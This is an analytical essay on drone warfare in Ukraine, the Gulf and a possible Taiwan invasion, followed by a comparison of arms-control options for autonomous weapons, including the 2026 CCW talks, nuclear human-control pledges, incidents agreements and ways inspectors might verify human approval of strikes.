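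The front has barely moved since. Black Bird Group, which tracks the war, calculated that Russia lost a net 88 square kilometres in November (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). The Institute for the Study of War found that Russia gained a net total of just under 20 square kilometres (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). The two groups disagree about which side gained ground, but both changes are tiny for a country of about 600,000 square kilometres.

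This is good evidence that an army can stop a larger one while both use drones in huge numbers, but weaker evidence that the drones were the reason. Both sides also had masses of drones in 2025, when Russia made its largest gains since 2022. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the slowdown partly to Ukrainian counterattacks, medium-range strikes and limits on Russia's use of Starlink, according to Charter97's *ISW* (2026). Drones probably contributed to some of these, but so did infantry, artillery and an American company's decision to restrict Starlink.

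The war in Ukraine therefore supports both arguments about drones. Russia could still bomb Ukraine even when it could hardly advance. Fenbert reports that the United Nations counted 95% more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025. Ukraine also bombed Russia with long-range drones, and its November strikes affected around 60% of Russia's oil-refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026).

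### What Iran's drones could and couldn't do

Iran's drones reached far behind any front line. The United Arab Emirates said that by 4 March it had detected 941 of them and intercepted 876, or 93%, according to Military Times (2026). Iran kept firing, and by 30 March it had launched almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds at Gulf countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). By then those countries had used at least 2,400 interceptors, close to the number they were known to have before the war.

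Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, reports that American forces had to pull back from some of their 13 bases in the region after Iranian strikes destroyed radars and aircraft. American aircraft then had to fly from farther away. This supports the argument that cheap weapons can threaten rear bases, though Iran's missiles did part of the damage. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* found that in the first week of the campaign, Iran used drones more to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up interceptors than to cause direct military damage.

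Reports disagree about how badly the Gulf states lost the cost exchange. Bruegel writes that they fired hundreds of Patriots at Shaheds. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says they generally used helicopters, other aircraft and short-range weapons instead, and the Irish Times' *‘It’s not sustainable’* (2026) describes Patriots as a last resort.

These accounts are compatible if the hundreds of Patriots were a small share of all the shots at drones. Crews often fire two interceptors at a ballistic missile, which would account for all 2,400. Francesco Schiavi, an analyst quoted by Military Times, cites estimates that the Gulf states may spend $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spends on drones. For a $35,000 Shahed, that is $700,000 to $980,000, far less than the price of one Patriot. The defenders were still outspending Iran, but by much less than comparing the prices of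 a Patriot and a Shahed suggests.

### Success in battle is not deterrence

Deterrence failed in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Neither army had nearly as many drones then as it does now, so the invasion doesn't show that massed drones fail to deter. Ukraine has since used drones to stop Russian troops, but this shows only what drones can do once a war has begun.

Iran is a better test because it already had a large arsenal of drones and missiles. The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February 2026, as Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* (2026) recounts. Iran's drones could not stop bombers and could only threaten bases, cities and oil exports in return. The war is therefore evidence against relying on cheap drones to deter attack by threatening retaliation, but it is weak evidence on whether they would deter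 an invasion by land or sea.

Russia's behaviour raises a harder problem for denial, because a defence can make an attack fail without persuading leaders to stop attacking. Smart and Pfarrer report that Ukraine's General Staff estimates 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November alone. Ukraine has reason to give a high number, but Russia clearly suffered heavy losses, gained almost no land and kept attacking. Its leaders may expect Ukraine to tire first, or fear what would happen to them at home if they stopped.

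### A "hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait

Taiwan is the most important case for denial with drones because China might invade it and the United States might defend it. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Pettyjohn and Campbell think Taiwan should carry out most of this drone defense itself. American drones would usually have to come from farther away, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them. CNAS (2024), the think tank where both work, had earlier called for "good enough" long-range drones that the Pentagon could afford to lose in large numbers.

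Their plan divides the approach to Taiwan into four zones.

| Distance from shore | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range drones, drone boats, underwater drones, anti-ship missiles | Damage ships and use up their interceptors |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, attack drones with a range of 50 to 100 km | Slow the landing craft and break up their formation |
| 5 km to the beach | Small drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft during the final ten minutes |
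| The beach | Mines, small drones, anti-tank missiles | Stop troops from moving inland |

Weapons in the outer zone need more range than the distances suggest. Aerial drones would need at least 300 kilometres so crews could launch them from many parts of Taiwan and have them search for targets. Boats would need about 750 kilometres so they could leave from the east coast and attack from several directions.

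Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to jam satellite navigation and radio links, so the long-range weapons would use their own sensors and attack any ship they met in a chosen area, which makes them autonomous weapon systems. This method requires only a rough idea of where the fleet is, but it wastes weapons on unimportant ships and could sink a neutral one. Near the beach, soldiers would pick the targets for drones with terminal guidance.

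Weather would affect both sides. Landing craft need fairly calm water, so China would probably choose conditions that also suit small drones. But China could pick a day of low cloud or haze, when cameras work badly. Weapons in the outer zone would also have to operate in rough seas.

### How many drones would it take?

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three. Taiwan has bought about 400 Harpoons, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. That is enough for eight such raids, or about 80 damaged ships, if every launcher survived, and Taiwan also makes its own anti-ship missiles. China has more than 140 major surface warships, as well as landing ships and civilian vessels. The estimate suggests that drones are much more useful for supplementing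 missiles than for replacing them.

Drones still look like good value. If 100 of them damage two or three ships, Taiwan would use 33 to 50 drones for each ship damaged, which at $35,000 per drone is less than $2 million. Later raids might damage more ships because the fleet would have fewer interceptors left.

Taiwan also doesn't have to hit every ship. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, so its ships would have to cross repeatedly. Five crossings without losses would deliver 95,000 troops. If Taiwan disabled 20% of the remaining ships on each inbound crossing, about 51,000 troops would arrive. If it disabled 40%, only about 26,000 would. Civilian ships would add to these numbers, but any ship lost early would still be unavailable for later crossings.

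Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that Taiwan's government wants to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats as part of a proposed $40 billion special budget. Trench Art, a commentary site, argues that Taiwan needs millions of small drones because Ukraine uses them up so fast. Taiwan's industry can make only 8,000 to 10,000 a year, according to figures that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite. At that rate, making 200,000 would take 20 to 25 years. Taiwan aims to make 180,000 a year by 2028 while avoiding Chinese parts. It also needs to have most of its drones in storage before a war starts, because China could bomb the factories and cut off imports.

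If that schedule led Chinese leaders to think Taiwan would be much harder to conquer after 2028, they would have a reason to attack before then. Xi Jinping has told his armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though this doesn't mean he has decided on war. A slow, public build-up could therefore be more dangerous than a quick one.

### How China could respond

China would try to destroy the drones before its fleet sailed. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect thousands of air and missile strikes at the start, and advise Taiwan to hide from the strikes and survive them because it can't stop them. They estimate that China could then send at least 100 fighters every two hours to hunt for launchers. Taiwan would need mobile air defences to keep those fighters from circling overhead.

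China could surround its troop ships with warships, decoys and fishing boats from its maritime militia. This would work well against drones that attack any vessel they find. If two of every three vessels were decoys or militia boats, and the drones couldn't tell the difference, only a third of the hits would land on troop ships or warships.

China also has a large drone industry. It could use cheap drones to exhaust Taiwan's air defences, as Iran did to those of the Gulf states. Or it could blockade the island instead of landing. Most of the weapons in the hellscape plan would be of little use against ships that stayed 200 kilometres away, although the long-range boats could reach them.

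No published wargame appears to have tested the full plan. In the best-known game of a Chinese invasion, published in 2023, CSIS ran the war 24 times. China usually failed when American forces fought, though both sides suffered heavy losses, and it won the one run in which Taiwan fought alone. Massed Taiwanese drones might change that result, but Pettyjohn and Campbell calculated their estimate of damaged ships without an opposing team that could adapt. They recommend that Taiwan test and refine the concept.

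Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, doubts that Taiwan will carry out the plan. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, he calls it "creative and brilliant" as an operation but politically unrealistic. Taiwan's armed forces prefer fighters and warships, partly because these make Taiwan look like a sovereign state. Different parties control the presidency and the legislature, and they disagree about how serious the threat from China is. Hutto also cites survey evidence that Taiwanese people who trust their military are more willing to fight, and he worries that replacing familiar weapons could weaken that trust.

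Hutto concludes that Taiwan still needs a firm American commitment. His point about military habits is persuasive, because armed forces elsewhere have also found drones easier to buy than to use well. His worry about public trust is more speculative, because the survey didn't ask about drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell agree that Taiwan lacks the necessary training and doctrine, so they and Hutto disagree mostly about whether it can change in time.

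### Why peace would prove little

If Taiwan builds its hellscape and China doesn't invade, the absence of a war would be weak evidence that the drones deterred an attack, even if they did. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 3% a year without effective deterrence from drones and 1% with it. Five years without an invasion would then have a probability of about 86% if the drones made no difference and 95% if they did. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the drones were an effective deterrent should raise that estimate to only about 53% after those five years, and would need more than a century without an invasion to reach 90%.

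China could have other reasons to hold back, such as fear of American intervention, concern about damage to its trade or doubts about its own generals. It might never have intended to invade. Or the drones might have prevented an invasion but led China to choose a blockade, which is also a form of attack.

Records of what Chinese leaders believed would be much better evidence. The case for deterrence would be strong if they showed that Xi postponed a landing because planners told him drones made it too risky. Outsiders are unlikely to see such records for decades. Until then, they can watch what China buys and practises, but that evidence is ambiguous. For example, a navy that fits more anti-drone guns to its landing ships takes the threat seriously, but may also expect to defeat it.

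## Which agreements would reduce the danger

Governments can negotiate over AI-enabled weapons without first settling whether massed drones deter attack. The proposals address different ways a war could start, so a successful agreement on one could leave the others as dangerous as before.

| Proposal | What governments would promise | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons | To give up some types and restrict where, when and what the rest may attack | Attacks that nobody intended or can call off |
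| Human control of nuclear launch | To leave every decision to use nuclear weapons to a person | A machine acting on a false alarm |
| Incident hotlines | To keep a line open and answer it | Accidents that look like attacks |
| Autonomous-incidents agreement | To follow rules of conduct when uncrewed craft meet a rival's forces | Clashes at close quarters |
| Separate nuclear and conventional command | To send nuclear and conventional orders through different networks | Conventional attacks that look like the start of a nuclear one |
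| Export controls | To license sales of weapons and important parts | Attacks by clients or armed groups that draw in major powers |

None of these would limit how many weapons a country may own, so an arms competition could continue under all six.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Diplomats have worked longest on limits for autonomous weapons, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Each protocol to this 1980 treaty restricts one kind of weapon and binds only the countries that join that protocol. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They last adopted a protocol in 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

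In September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's expert group agreed on "elements" for a future text. Under these, armed forces would keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and ensure that people could stop them where feasible. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report on the conference's final document and working papers. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the experts' report as "significantly watered down". The group had not agreed to ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict or weapons that target people, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants both bans.

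The review conference in November had to decide what the experts should do next.

| Proposal or decision | Type of text | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven treaty supporters | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Committee chair Elmer Schialer of Peru | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
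| Adopted by the conference | Legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the final document, the experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Although the mandate does not use the word "negotiate", it goes further than the previous one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the experts must also agree on their recommendation by consensus, so a country that opposed a treaty this year can block one in 2028.

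*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, since governments will now write a text but none has agreed to be bound by it.

Russia resisted hardest on procedure. Its objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), and members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. On substance, it argues that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons (Jurist).

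The United States objected mainly to making a text binding. In a working paper, it argued that governments could revise voluntary guidance as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. Israel also opposed binding rules. According to Bruun and colleagues, it had questioned the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025, partly because it was unclear whether the requirement would apply during design as well as use.

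China's position is harder to determine. It abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2025 and again in a committee vote in October 2026. Amnesty International, cited in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, says China, like the United States, Russia and India, prefers national guidelines or existing law. In 2022 China proposed a ban on weapons that have several features at once, including that nobody could stop them after launch, so the ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch.

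Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. More countries, 163, voted for the October resolution, but it asked for negotiations on an "instrument", which need not be binding. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not, but two EU diplomats told Politico that all four also resisted binding rules in Geneva.

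Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia could not veto that treaty, but it would not have to join. The treaty might protect civilians in many countries without binding any of the powers whose rivalry could cause a much larger war.

### Why a lawful weapon can still be destabilising

The laws of war cover whom a weapon may attack and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, but not whether the weapon gives a rival a reason to strike first. Suppose a country keeps drones circling 50 kilometres from a rival's fleet. It programs them to attack only warships, within a small area and for one hour, under a named commander who can recall them. The drones could meet every element the experts agreed in September and still leave the fleet's admiral only a few minutes to respond.

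A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would save lives in many conflicts but would hardly affect the danger of escalation between major powers. For example, a missile launcher in an empty forest is a lawful target in a war, and attacking it would endanger few civilians. If the launcher belongs to a nuclear force, however, destroying it could be one of the most escalatory acts of the war.

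Some humanitarian rules would help indirectly. Limits on the area and duration of a drone's mission make it less likely to stray across a border. A working recall signal would give a leader time to change his mind, as Kennedy did in 1962 when he held back the planned attack on Cuba. A ban on unpredictable weapons should prevent some accidents. But negotiators mainly concerned with preventing war between major powers would probably add other limits, such as a minimum distance between autonomous weapons and a rival's nuclear bases.

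### How inspectors might check for human approval

Suppose two rivals promise that a person will approve every target that their long-range drones attack. Each lets the other's inspectors visit its bases.

The inspectors could start by checking whether a drone has a radio that can receive messages. If it doesn't, nobody can approve a target that it finds after launch, so it should be programmed to attack only targets that someone chose beforehand. A drone with a radio might still attack without waiting for approval, so the inspectors also need to know what its software does.

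Inspectors could read the drones' program and calculate its digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one line. On later visits they would pick drones at random and compare fingerprints. If a country had changed the software on 5% of its drones, testing 60 would expose at least one altered drone about 95% of the time. If it had changed only 1%, the chance would fall to about 45%.

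Inspecting a drone's software works only if the program shown to inspectors is the one the drone runs. Special chips can make it much harder to substitute another program, but each side would have to trust whoever made them. A rival that read the program would also learn how to deceive the drone. Crews could load new software on the whole fleet an hour after the inspectors left.

A physical lock would take longer to defeat. The United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with devices that prevent them from arming without a code. A drone's warhead could have a similar circuit that needed a code from an operator's console. Inspectors could open a few warheads at random to check the circuit. A government that wanted to cheat would have to rewire thousands of warheads, which might take weeks and would involve many people who could reveal it.

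If an agreement required a human to approve strikes by sending codes, an operator could still send them to an entire swarm before launch, without having seen any targets. To prevent this, each code would have to work for only one target and for only a few minutes. The drone would then need a radio link late in its flight, when the enemy is most likely to be jamming it. The central difficulty with requiring human approval is that the rule is hardest to follow when radio links are jammed, which is the condition that led armies to adopt autonomy.

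Inspectors could also check records after a strike. Each console would log the time of every approval and the picture the operator saw, and each entry would include a digital fingerprint of the one before. A government that gave a neutral country the latest fingerprint every day could not later rewrite the log without being found out. It could show a rival the entry for one disputed strike and keep the others secret. It could still enter false information at the time, but it would have to do so before knowing which strike would cause a dispute.

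Such records could show when approval was only a formality. If two operators approved 1,000 targets in an hour, each spent an average of about seven seconds per target. Inspectors could tell from this pace that the operators had not considered every target carefully, though not which targets they had neglected.

These checks could make cheating slower and more likely to leave evidence, which would make restraint less risky for the other side, but no combination of them would prove that a person will approve every attack in a future war. Limits on where large drones may be based would be easier to verify, since satellites can watch runways and launch sites. Such limits would be harder to verify for small drones, which fit in an ordinary truck.

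### Human control of nuclear launch

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is a political commitment that does not legally bind later leaders. Neither government appears to have renounced it, but neither has published more detailed rules. Russia was not part of it. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged every nuclear-armed state to make the same promise. Many participants supported the principle at UN talks on military AI in Geneva in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

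Checking this promise would be harder than checking drones, because no nuclear power would let a rival examine its launch system. Governments could describe which people must act between a warning and a launch, or let foreign officers observe part of an exercise. Either step could build some confidence, although a government could fake it.

Governments that doubt they could retaliate after an attack are the most tempted to break a promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the promise is least reliable in the most dangerous cases. It also doesn't cover what happens before the decision. A president with six minutes to choose, who receives a false warning from one program and a list of options from another, is still in control in the sense that Biden and Xi meant.

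### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems properly, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration has no expiry date, so it formally still stands, but it has no inspectors or penalties, and its influence depends largely on whether the United States promotes it.

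American support for such efforts has weakened. In December 2025 the United States was one of five countries to vote against a UN resolution on military AI that 167 supported. Two months later, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed the summit's declaration of non-binding principles on human responsibility, testing and training. The United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits, in 2023 and 2024, while China had endorsed only the first.

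These declarations can still spread good testing practices among allies, which may prevent some accidents, but they give a rival little reassurance because the rival has no way to learn whether anyone followed them.

### Hotlines and rules for close encounters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea, and some collided. The two governments responded in 1972 with the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. The navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, and it remained in force through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

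Compliance with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was easy to check because a captain whose ship was in danger could see the violation. Both sides also had ships and sailors to lose, so neither gained much from breaking the rules. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021.

An agreement on encounters at sea might require uncrewed boats and aircraft to stay a set distance from crewed ships, broadcast that nobody is aboard, and avoid flight paths that look like an attack. Each country would give the other a contact who could recall its uncrewed craft. Ships could document violations with radar and video, without anyone inspecting software.

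Governments would have more incentive to cheat than in 1972. A government could send a cheap drone towards a rival's ship to see how its defences reacted, lose no crew if the ship fired on the drone, and blame a malfunction. The agreement would therefore have to hold the owner responsible for what a drone did, whatever the cause. It would not restrain a government that had decided to attack. A ship's crew also could not verify a broadcast saying that a nearby drone was under human control.

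A hotline would help after an accident. The two sides can make regular test calls to check that it works, but they cannot make each other answer or tell the truth. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. India had a military hotline with Pakistan but still waited two days to admit its accidental missile launch of 2022. A phone call would also come too late to stop a clash between swarms, though it could prevent a second wave.

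Chinese officials have a more basic objection to rules for close encounters, which is that they make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. They have compared the rules to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver. Lin-Greenberg sees a similar moral hazard in drones. The strength of the objection depends on whether American patrols would decrease without such rules. The patrols continued for years when encounters were much less regulated, so the rules probably prevent more accidents than they cause.

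### Separating nuclear from conventional command

If a country sent nuclear and conventional orders through different satellites and headquarters, an enemy could disrupt its army without cutting off its nuclear force. Rivals could see some of the new satellites and buildings but could not verify which messages passed through them. The main reasons to cheat on an agreement to separate them would be to avoid the expense of a second network and to protect conventional traffic by sending it through a nuclear satellite, which an enemy would be afraid to attack. Separation would do nothing about missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, or about a missile submarine that an enemy mistakes for an attack submarine.

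Countries would give up less by promising not to attack certain sites. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Major powers might similarly promise not to attack or interfere with early-warning satellites. Compliance would be fairly easy to judge if a satellite exploded, but much harder if it stopped working. In a war, a country would be tempted to attack a satellite that also helped the enemy's conventional missiles find their targets.

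### Tighter export controls

Current export controls miss small drones and ordinary computer parts. Governments could agree to license complete AI guidance units and long-range attack drones of any size. They could check compliance by comparing customs records with parts from recovered wreckage, as Ukraine already does. Sellers would have an incentive to use intermediaries, and a government that wanted to arm a client would have an incentive to ignore violations. Better controls could delay some attacks by proxies, but they would barely affect the arsenals of the United States, China and Russia, which can all build their own weapons or already have suppliers.

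### Binding rules or smaller steps

The best argument for binding rules is that they can outlast the government that accepts them. They also give allies and arms companies a clearer reason to refuse to build a weapon. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them widely, and the United States, Russia and China eventually joined the ban. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants governments to agree on rules for autonomous weapons "before it is too late", as Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Delay makes agreement harder, since armies seldom give up weapons already built into their plans.

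The ban on blinding lasers is a weak guide to whether major powers would accept strict limits on autonomous weapons now. Blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons did not, whereas autonomy solves the urgent problem of jamming.

Supporters of narrower measures would start with behaviour that both sides can observe. Rivals can agree on how close a drone may come to a ship without agreeing on what "autonomous" means or revealing any code. Each also benefits when the other complies, even if they remain enemies. These measures leave the weapons in place, and governments may use a modest agreement to avoid a stronger one. But governments can pursue both, and an incidents agreement between two navies would not need the consent of 128 countries.

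The most serious objection to limits on the weapons themselves is that they could weaken defenders. If Taiwan had to approve each target, Chinese jamming could defeat the "hellscape" plan. Ukraine would face the same problem near the front. Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have decided to leave it because they fear a Russian invasion. Countries may not stay in a ban for long if a likely attacker ignores it.

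Countries could agree to limit autonomous weapons by location, using them freely on their own territory and in their own waters but not near a rival's bases. This would favour defenders in most places, and a weapon's location would be easier to check than its software. The rule would not work for Taiwan, because China claims the island as its own territory and could argue that the rule allowed Chinese drones there and prohibited American ones. Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so it could not defend its own interpretation as a member of either.

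An incidents agreement avoids the dispute over who owns the water, because ships can keep their distance from each other without settling it. It looks like the most useful agreement that the United States and China could realistically reach. Neither side would have to give up a weapon, and a captain could see a violation on radar without an inspector.
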